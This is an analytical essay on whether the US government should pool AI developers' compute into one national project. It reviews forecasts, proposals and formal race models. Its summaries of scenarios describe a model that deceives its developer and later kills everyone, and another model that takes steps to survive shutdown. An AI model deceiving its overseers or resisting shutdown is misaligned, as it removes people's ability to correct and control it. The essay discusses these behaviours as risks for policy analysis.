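Giving the leading developer half of its rivals' compute can add as much to its research as giving it all of their compute, if taking everything means it must also serve their customers. Suppose every developer uses half of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025. The leader has 30 of the 100 units and uses 15 for research and training. If it took over all 100 units and everyone's customers, it would have 50 for research. It would also have 50 if the order moved only the 35 units that its rivals use for research. The rivals could then keep serving their customers with existing models but could not develop new ones.

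Research does not speed up in proportion to compute either. Berg and Ho point out that developers work up to a very large run through a series of smaller ones, which test whether the method will work and must be done one after another. If a year's work includes five months of these steps and seven months that extra chips can shorten, 3.3 times the compute cuts the total to about seven months, which makes the work 1.7 times as fast. A government order would also transfer chips but not the people who know how to use them.

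This last correction may become smaller as AI takes over more of the research. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues written as a story, describes hundreds of thousands of AI systems doing research at one company. They produce ideas so quickly that the company is limited mainly by the compute to test them. In that situation, tripling the compute might come close to tripling the pace of research.

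### An AI project the size of Apollo

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also consider what would happen if the government paid for more chips. They imagine a US government project that takes over private AI compute and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Those shares were 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy.

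Berg and Ho estimate the project's compute in two ways. At the price and speed of the H100, with some allowance for better chips, $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. The trend in Nvidia's sales implies about 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States, enough for 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days. They settle on 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by the end of 2027, which is 500 times the largest run known when they wrote. They think the project would bring a run of that size forward by about two years.

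Pooling accounts for about one of those years, and funding accounts for the rest of the gain. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which implies that this project starts with only 20 to 25 per cent of the total.

The number of chips still looks reasonable. The five American hyperscalers owned roughly 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 27 million two years later would be only 2.5 times as many. The electricity estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho expect the whole cluster to need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average, and conclude that power would not hold the project back. With Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity in November 2026, the same cluster would need about 23 gigawatts. Newer chips will narrow the gap, but part of it arises because Berg and Ho assume 40 per cent utilisation,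 and a builder has to provide for more than the average load. Berg and Ho also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby power stations under the Defense Production Act, but the part of the Act that authorised requisitioning lapsed in 1953.

Berg and Ho do not predict or recommend such a project. They add that a war over Taiwan might lead a government to start one, but would also cut off much of the chip supply.

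### The commission's proposal and Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known official proposal appears in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) and full report. Congress created the commission to advise it on the economic relationship with China and its effects on national security. The first of the commission's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as MeriTalk reported.

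The commission's recommendation is more modest than its name suggests, because it does not require companies to merge or surrender their compute. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and authority for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give a DX rating, the highest priority rating, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This would put AI ahead of most other defence programmes in the queue for transformers or chips, but it would not put one AI company ahead of another if all their orders had the same rating.

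The commission also gave little argument for the recommendation. The essay *Questions unasked and unanswered* observes that the 800-page report uses the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else, even though one section covers AI competition at length. The essay suggests that somebody inserted the recommendation late. Congress is not known to have acted on it, and the Genesis Mission does not concentrate compute in this way.

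Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government AGI project rather than proposing one. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected officials in Washington to become frightened by AI "somewhere around 26/27" and start such a project. He reasoned that developers would soon spend enough to build AGI, that AGI would decide military competition, and that no state would leave it to start-ups. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds these premises believable but denies that a government takeover must follow.

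So far, events support the reply more than Aschenbrenner's forecast. By early December 2026, the US government had threatened one developer with the Defense Production Act, taken two of its models off the market for about three weeks, and signed contracts with several other developers, but it had not merged any of these developers. Still, these events show officials treating AI as a matter of national security, as Aschenbrenner expected, and his forecast has some time left to come true.

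### Consolidation in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes most fully how an order might gather compute. The story splits into two endings after its leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, discovers that its best model is deceiving it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the model, whose successor eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the model down, rebuilds from an older one that researchers can monitor more easily, and loses its lead over the Chinese company DeepCent.

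The President then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The shares of the world's AI compute change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other American owners | 50% | 20% |
| China, almost all for DeepCent | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |

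Other American owners keep the remaining 20 per cent, which is in small clusters, serves critical purposes, or would be too hard to collect and secure. OpenBrain's compute grows 2.5-fold, an increase that would take about eight months if compute grew fourfold a year. Its advantage over DeepCent rises from 2:1 to 5:1, which lets it slowly regain the lead.

In the story, the takeover faces few legal obstacles because the losing companies' leaders agree to it. They accept token payments, file no lawsuits, and receive places in the new organisation. According to a note in the story, if they resisted, the takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

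A 50 per cent share would be harder to reach in practice. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the AI compute in operation worldwide, and the five leading American developers together had about 38 per cent. A government that wanted half the world's compute in one project would have to merge all five and then take nearly two million more H100-equivalents from other users, such as cloud customers and advertising systems.

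The slowdown ending turns out well for most people, but it is poor evidence for consolidation. OpenBrain also brings in dozens of outside safety researchers and changes how its models reason, so the story doesn't show how much the extra compute contributed. The ending also leaves about ten to twenty executives and officials in control of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at every cognitive task, and it is luck that they use it kindly. In an appendix titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

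*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, makes two main changes to the story. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals only a month behind, and its best model takes steps to survive being shut down. When evidence mounts that this model is dangerous, the government has a rival's model test it, then sells most of OpenBrain's compute to that rival, whose model looks more trustworthy. The rival devotes 20 per cent of its compute to alignment and control. The government can choose the safer developer only because it had not already pooled the companies' compute.

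### The case for one project

Supporters of a single project expect it to end the race between domestic developers, lengthen the lead over foreign rivals to allow time for safety work, protect its models from theft, and be accountable to the public. These claims are largely independent, and some are much stronger than others.

The most straightforward benefit of a single project is that it ends the race between domestic developers. Two companies a month apart both have a reason to skip a six-week test, but a project with no domestic rival lacks that reason. The number of developers also affects the risk. If each of five developers had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a disastrous system, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one did. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 23 per cent. The true threshold is lower because developers use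 similar methods and would often make the same mistakes.

The research group Forethought examines this benefit in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and expects it to be real but perhaps small. Teams within a project can race each other. Competitors also have some incentives to be careful. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and can win customers with a more reliable product. The government could also set rules for several developers instead of merging them, so a single project should be compared with regulated competition rather than with competition as it is today.

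The second claim is that speeding up the leading country can, paradoxically, reduce the pressure to race. A developer with a 16-month lead can pause for six months and stay ahead, whereas a three-month lead is too short for that. This helps only if pooling compute lengthens the lead and the project's leaders are willing to use it to pause.

Pooling lengthens the lead only if the rival does not pool as well. Suppose the leading American and Chinese developers each have 30 per cent of their own country's compute. If both governments pool everything, each developer's compute grows 3.3-fold. The ratio between them stays the same, but both reach dangerous capabilities about ten months sooner, which is worse for safety than if neither had pooled. Forethought adds that bureaucracy and fewer independent sources of ideas might slow a merged project.

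A government's willingness to pause is just as doubtful. If it had closed four companies to beat China, it would find it hard to explain why the fifth should stop and wait. *AI 2027* illustrates how much a pause might slow research, where the monitored model speeds it up about 20-fold and the dangerous model it replaces would have sped it up 70-fold.

Security is a stronger argument for a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that favours deeper government involvement, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is even partly true, any American lead is much smaller than it appears, because a thief who copies a model's weights catches up at once. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and better access to government expertise.

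Forethought accepts that a single project could make models easier to protect, but it would also be a more attractive target, so attackers would start earlier and try harder. A very large project would have more employees who could leak information and more buildings that intruders could enter. The government could also offer the same protection to several companies. Forethought tentatively thinks a single project would do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the resources to keep trying.

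The public oversight argument for a single project is that officials can watch one organisation more closely than five, and can make it adopt a safeguard everywhere at once. They could also be sure that nobody else was secretly doing the same dangerous work at a similar scale, though these benefits depend on who oversees the officials.

### The case against

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. But if those assumptions are true, China must regard an American superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and may prefer sabotage or war to losing. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control the systems.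 And if the United States wins, whoever controls the project may be too powerful for democratic institutions to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that neither raced and races only because it fears the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A government-led project with a wartime name would be strong evidence to the other side that its fear is justified.

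Someone who favours racing could answer that superintelligence might be very useful without being decisive, so China would not go to war over it. That is a reasonable view, but it weakens the case for emergency powers. They could also answer that the project might finish before China understood what it was doing, but this seems unlikely for clusters that Epoch AI can follow from satellite images. An obvious response for China would be to move against Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips that a pooled project would need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

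Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. Mainly for this reason, its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it calls this guess very uncertain. Competing developers have to sell their good models to stay in business, so outsiders can use models close to the best. A single project could keep its best models to itself. It would also work closely with one President, while five companies would have more distance from the government and from each other. Fewer independent experts would be able to notice if someone had secretly trained the models to obey a particular person.

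A single project might have rules against this. For example, it could license other companies to adapt and sell its models, and the law could bar it from political lobbying. Forethought replies that a company shares its technology because it would otherwise lose to competitors, while a single project would share it because of a policy, which the people in charge can change.

Pooling also means that one mistake can affect the whole project. If a flawed model writes the code, guards the network and helps to train its successor, as in *AI 2027*, nobody outside the project has a comparable model to check it with. In the same scenario, centralisation lets the Chinese company DeepCent improve its security quickly, but having a single point of failure means it must work more cautiously and add internal checks, which slows it down.

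Safety research could lose variety in the same way. Nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will work, if any does, and five companies will probably back more approaches than one. Separate companies also have different prejudices, so one may pursue an idea that another has dismissed. This objection is less serious than the others because a single project can deliberately pursue several approaches, though it can't easily reproduce a rival's interest in proving it wrong. The Manhattan Project developed several methods of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would succeed. In *AI 2027*, the merged project does better at safety than OpenBrain did alone, partly because the newcomers disagree with the existing staff.

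*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with three other courses of action. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. They rate the four options by judgement rather than calculation.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting dictatorship |
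|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, similar to the present | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project makes misuse much less likely than it is now, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models. It makes war and dictatorship more likely, and in Barnett and Scher's view it does little about loss of control. They list seven things that the project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, building systems that do what people intend, and preventing a seizure of power. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all seven would be just under half. They are not quite independent, since competent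 leaders would improve the odds on several at once, but the need to succeed at all seven is still some reason to doubt the plan.

### Designs for a national or allied project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US project to develop AGI less dangerous if it happens, without taking a position on whether it should. Her most important proposal is a board of technical experts that could forbid the project from training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom. Congress would have to grant the board this authority by law. Before each new stage of development, the project would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe. Senior leaders and ordinary technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause.

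She also wants warnings to reach senior leaders quickly. Technical teams would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and whenever "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's trigger for new tests was a twofold increase, Anthropic's was fourfold and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If a pooled project's first training run were 3.3 times as large as the run before it, it would set off OpenAI's trigger, but without better methods it would not set off the other two.

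For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. To keep safety research varied, each approach would have its own team, and teams would merge only if one approach looked especially promising.

These precautions are sensible, and most would be worth having in a private company too. Their weakness is that they rely on the government to restrain itself. A President who had started the project to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule a board that wanted to wait, and Congress might well side with the President.

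An allied project would divide control among several governments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by the United States alone or by a large technology company. An American priority order can't bind factories in the other countries that the chip supply depends on, but an allied project could include those countries.

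The partnership would grow in stages. The members would agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase their investment according to the results. They would then bring in the remaining private projects, and after that seek agreements with adversaries. Compute would therefore be combined last, once the institution had been shown to work, whereas an emergency order would gather the compute first and leave the institution for later. But Belfield thinks that building all this may take years or decades, which is too slow for a government that expects superintelligence in two years. The proposal also assumes that the largest training runs will become too expensive for nearly all private companies, though the richest have kept up so far.

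Forethought has considered a still wider version in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes on how governments could develop AGI together. One note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought presents the work as unfinished.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, recommends a different approach in *AI 2040* (July 2026). Its "Plan A" is an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040. The two governments would control where AI chips go, but would not give them to a single developer. The plan aims to have "multiple companies across multiple countries" advance slowly and safely (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026).

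Under Plan A, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models, but in data centres that both governments could inspect. The governments would enforce the same limit on how capable the models could be, and raise it together. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the centres that train the most advanced models would also have to publish their methods, including their alignment techniques. This would slow the race without creating one very powerful project.

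Plan A depends on each government being able to tell whether the other is cheating. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a co-author of *AI 2027*, reports the team's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. The team thinks a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build anything decisive with them. These estimates come from the plan's supporters, and if the hidden share were several times larger, the plan would have much less time to work.

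### The facts on which the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how China would respond. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned less compute than Anthropic alone was using, so China could not match an American project's compute even if Beijing pooled all of it. A faster Chinese project is therefore less of a worry, but theft, sabotage and pressure on Taiwan are more likely, because they would be China's better options. In *AI 2027*, China centralises before the United States does. If that happened, an American order would be less provocative, because China would already have centralised.

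The case for pooling also depends on how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligence. Pooling saves perhaps seven to sixteen months. If researchers need only a few extra months, the existing lead may be enough without pooling. If they need decades, which Barnett and Scher think possible, pooling would not provide enough time, and only an agreement to stop would. Pooling therefore makes the difference only if the work takes around one or two years, and supporters of a single project seldom give a reason to expect that.

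The sides also disagree about how many developers the government could protect and supervise at once. If it can protect three or four companies from foreign spies and make them all run the same safety tests, merging them adds little except compute. If it has only enough experts to supervise one company properly, the case for a single project is much stronger. The government could test its capacity fairly cheaply by trying to secure two companies before merging any.

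The hardest thing to predict is whether the people in charge of such a project would give up control when the law required it. The Manhattan Project offers some encouragement. The Army ran it in secret with very little supervision from Congress, yet complied when a 1946 law moved the work to a civilian commission. But atomic bombs were of no use to the generals in an argument with Congress, whereas a superintelligence could write speeches, plan lobbying and find legal loopholes for whoever controlled it.

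## How race pressure affects care: the formal models

Supporters of pooling compute expect a developer with a longer lead to take more care. Economists and political scientists have examined this claim with mathematical models of technology races. The models show what has to be true for a longer lead to help, and in some of them a longer lead does harm. They cannot predict what a particular company would do.

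### The original model

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

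A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

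### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the follower can win only by taking slightly less care than s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to the follower. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The follower therefore stays behind if

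s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. Its care equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins with care of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If both teams start with full care, the follower can cut its care to just under 0.8 and win. That is worth about 0.8 to it, whereas a safe win by the leader is worth only 0.5. The leader responds by cutting its own care slightly, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader's care reaches 0.4. The follower would then have to cut its care to 0.2 to win. Winning would be worth 0.2 to it, no more than it gets by letting the leader win (half of 0.4), so it stops.

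A compute order would change the lead. The formula gives these results for enmity of 0.5.

| Effect of the order | Lead | Winner's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Levels the teams | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Puts the follower ahead by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The last row is relevant to a government that wants to replace the leader with a developer it trusts more. If both developers have the same preferences, the follower has to move from 0.2 behind to 0.2 ahead before the winner takes as much care as it did without the order. A smaller transfer makes the race closer and more dangerous.

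Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead, and it doesn't require anyone to give up chips. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a lead of 0.2 is enough for care of 0.8.

### More teams

When teams know each other's capabilities and are equally hostile, only the nearest rival affects how much care the leader takes. For example, if three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5, the leader's care is 0.4. Closing the second team would widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 and raise care to 1, but closing the third would leave care at 0.4 because the second team would still be just as close.

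Adding teams still makes a race more dangerous on average, because the two best are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams the average lead is μ/(n + 1), which falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5.

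| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, if capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

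In two models from 2026, more competitors also mean more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each divide their compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching that more advanced AI earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them.

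| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, and the other risk figures follow from it. If three racing laboratories instead face a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In Gan's comparison of two laboratories with three, every laboratory keeps its own compute and nobody receives the missing laboratory's chips, so the comparison does not forecast the effect of a merger.

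Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to modelling a merger because they divide a fixed pool of resources among firms. When more firms share the pool, a larger share of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it is built. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. More chips for every developer could therefore lower the risk when there are two developers and raise it when there are six, or the reverse.

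### Knowledge of rivals' progress

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the most care when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A developer can be unsure of its own capability even if it knows exactly how many chips it has, because it may not know how hard AGI will be to build. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the race. Knowing everyone's is safer in the table above, but with enmity of 1, two teams and μ = 2, it raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent.

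*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by letting the weaker side win by luck. Two states choose their care as before, but a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning, and a parameter called decisiveness sets by how much. If two equal states take the same care and one then cuts its care by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 per cent at a decisiveness of 1, and to 73 per cent at a decisiveness of 10. Cutting corners is therefore tempting only at the higher decisiveness. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's care approaches Δ/e, the original model's formula.

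Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close take less care.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information when the real gap is large. Soviet leaders boasted about their production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could instead of giving up. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

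A compute order could make developers' capabilities more public. If the Commerce Department's allocation plan became known, rivals could learn a good deal from it about who was ahead. In this model, that information would be useful if the order left one developer far in front, but dangerous if it left two nearly level in a decisive race.

These models treat care as a choice each side makes once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm earns more as it becomes more capable and less as its rival does.

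The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, even without government. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, though it does not rule out a race.

Transparency helps in this model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases an AI model can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. The result probably differs from the original model's because firms here can use information to respond to a rival's sprint, which a team that makes a single choice cannot do.

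### Safety work that also improves the product

In the original formula, each unit of care reduces speed by one unit. If it reduces speed by k units instead, the score becomes c − ks, and the same derivation gives care of Δ/(ke). With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises care from 0.4 to 0.8, as doubling the lead would. If safety work does not slow teams down, both can take full care however close they are.

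Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build this idea into a model of compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between safety, which improves with compute at rate α, and performance, which improves at rate β. The parameter θ measures how much harder a better system is to make safe. It can be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are safe.

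A developer that doubles both kinds of compute multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling both kinds of compute raises that chance to 89 per cent if θ is −1, leaves it unchanged if θ is 1, and lowers it to 74 per cent if θ is 2. So whether more compute makes a developer safer depends on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier AI.

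Better safety methods can also encourage developers to take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this risk compensation. In their model, making the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer can lead a state to use it instead of a weaker version that it understood better.

A change to the original model produces a similar effect. Suppose a discovery halves the danger at every level of care, so that a team with no precautions has a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader kept its care at 0.4, the risk would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. But taking less care is now less dangerous for the follower, so the leader has to lower its own care to 0.2, the level at which the follower cannot overtake even with no care, and the risk falls only to 40 per cent.

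### A foreign rival that reacts

In the two-team derivation, the follower's enmity is the one that matters, because the follower decides whether to gamble. This suggests an extension to several rivals with different levels of enmity. The leader must deter every rival from gambling, so its care equals the smallest value, across rivals, of its lead over a rival divided by that rival's enmity.

Suppose a domestic rival is 0.2 behind the leader with enmity of 0.25, and a foreign rival is 0.4 behind with enmity of 0.8. The domestic rival alone would allow the leader care of 0.8, but the foreign rival allows only 0.5, even though it is further behind. Closing the domestic rival would therefore raise the leader's care only if the domestic rival's chips extended the leader's lead over the foreign rival, which may respond.

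| Situation | Lead over the foreign rival | Foreign rival's enmity | Leader's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The leader gains 0.2 from the order | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| The foreign state pools its own compute and gains 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The order also makes the foreign state more hostile | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the order leaves things worse than at the start. The third row probably overstates China's response, since China has far less compute, but theft of the leader's model would shorten the lead just as effectively.

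*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the concern about hostility. Like Katzke and Futerman, it argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, partly because when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

Stafford and colleagues study how far behind a rival has to be before it gives up. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and choose in each period whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits. A very hostile laggard that is capable enough to have a real chance of winning cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This conflicts with the original model, in which evenly matched teams take no care. The results differ because waiting is worthwhile in this model, where each of two evenly matched states can hope to win later with a safer version.

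On this view, an order that turned a close foreign competitor into a frustrated one could be more dangerous than no order, while an order that left the competitor hopelessly behind would be the safest of the three.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Unlike the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they fear it less and are nearly equal, both race. When one state is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. A longer lead could therefore result in the American project stopping while its rivals continue.

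*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hit everyone whoever moved first, so it doesn't affect each player's choice between moving first and letting the other do so. The two models differ mainly on whether one side's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. Restraint achieves little if a rival would build the same dangerous system a month later.

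A leader can also offer a laggard something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large, so an order that greatly widened the gap could rule it out.

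### Rules instead of transfers

A government could also require care directly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose between a safe and an unsafe strategy and tend to copy whichever has done better. Unsafe developers move faster but risk losing their gains in a disaster.

In the model, when the prize is large and can be won soon, rules are useful within a middle range of risk. For example, if unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and its risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, developers as a group do better by hurrying, so a rule would leave them worse off. Above 78 per cent, the safe strategy spreads without a rule. Between these limits, developers would all be better off if they were all careful, but the unsafe strategy spreads anyway. The limits count only the developers' own gains and losses, so they understate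 the case for rules if a disaster would also harm the public.

According to Jensen and colleagues, a later paper by Han and co-authors found that taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation.

People may not play such games as the theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which the unsafe choice always brings a larger immediate reward but adds to a risk that only the winner eventually faces. The leading language models played more extremely than people did, and people's choices varied more. These differences are a reason to be cautious about equilibrium results in general, especially if developers start taking strategic advice from their own models.

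In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety research instead of 5 lowers the risk in a three-way race from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories undo part of the benefit by moving compute from customers to capability research, which rises from 50 to 75 per cent of the total. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers the risk to 4 per cent. If only one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals still put 35 per cent of their compute into capability research, and the risk is 57 per cent.

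### What the models imply for compute orders

Jensen and colleagues come closest to modelling a compute order directly. In their model, making compute cheaper for only one developer reduces safety at first, unless better systems are fairly easy to make safe. If the subsidy is very large, the other developers can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety and the chance of disaster approaches zero. An order would also take chips from the rivals, so it would probably reach the point where safety improves with fewer chips than a subsidy would need.

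This result assumes that the favoured developer wants only to win and that the prize is the same whenever it arrives. A government that wanted powerful AI as soon as possible for its own sake might spend the extra compute on speed even with no competitor left. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by computing many cases rather than proving them in general.

Choosing a careful developer to subsidise is not a reliable solution either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors do. If their views differ only slightly, the subsidy can do more harm than good, because the competitors cut corners to keep up.

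Small and medium-sized orders therefore look the most dangerous. If officials use rated orders to build a government project that ends up slightly behind the leading company, they will have taken chips from commercial users and created a close rival, which is the worst thing they could do in the original model. Giving the same chips to the leader would make the race safer in that model but would also make the leader more powerful.

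The models cannot be used to calculate how many chips a safe lead requires. They define a lead as a difference in capability relative to the speed a team can gain by cutting corners, and nobody knows how to convert H100-equivalents into that unit. Transferring all the compute of four rivals to the leader might save it 10 to 16 months, but in the models' unit this could be a lead of 0.2 or 2, depending on how much time a careless follower could save.

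### Care and speed do not lie on one line

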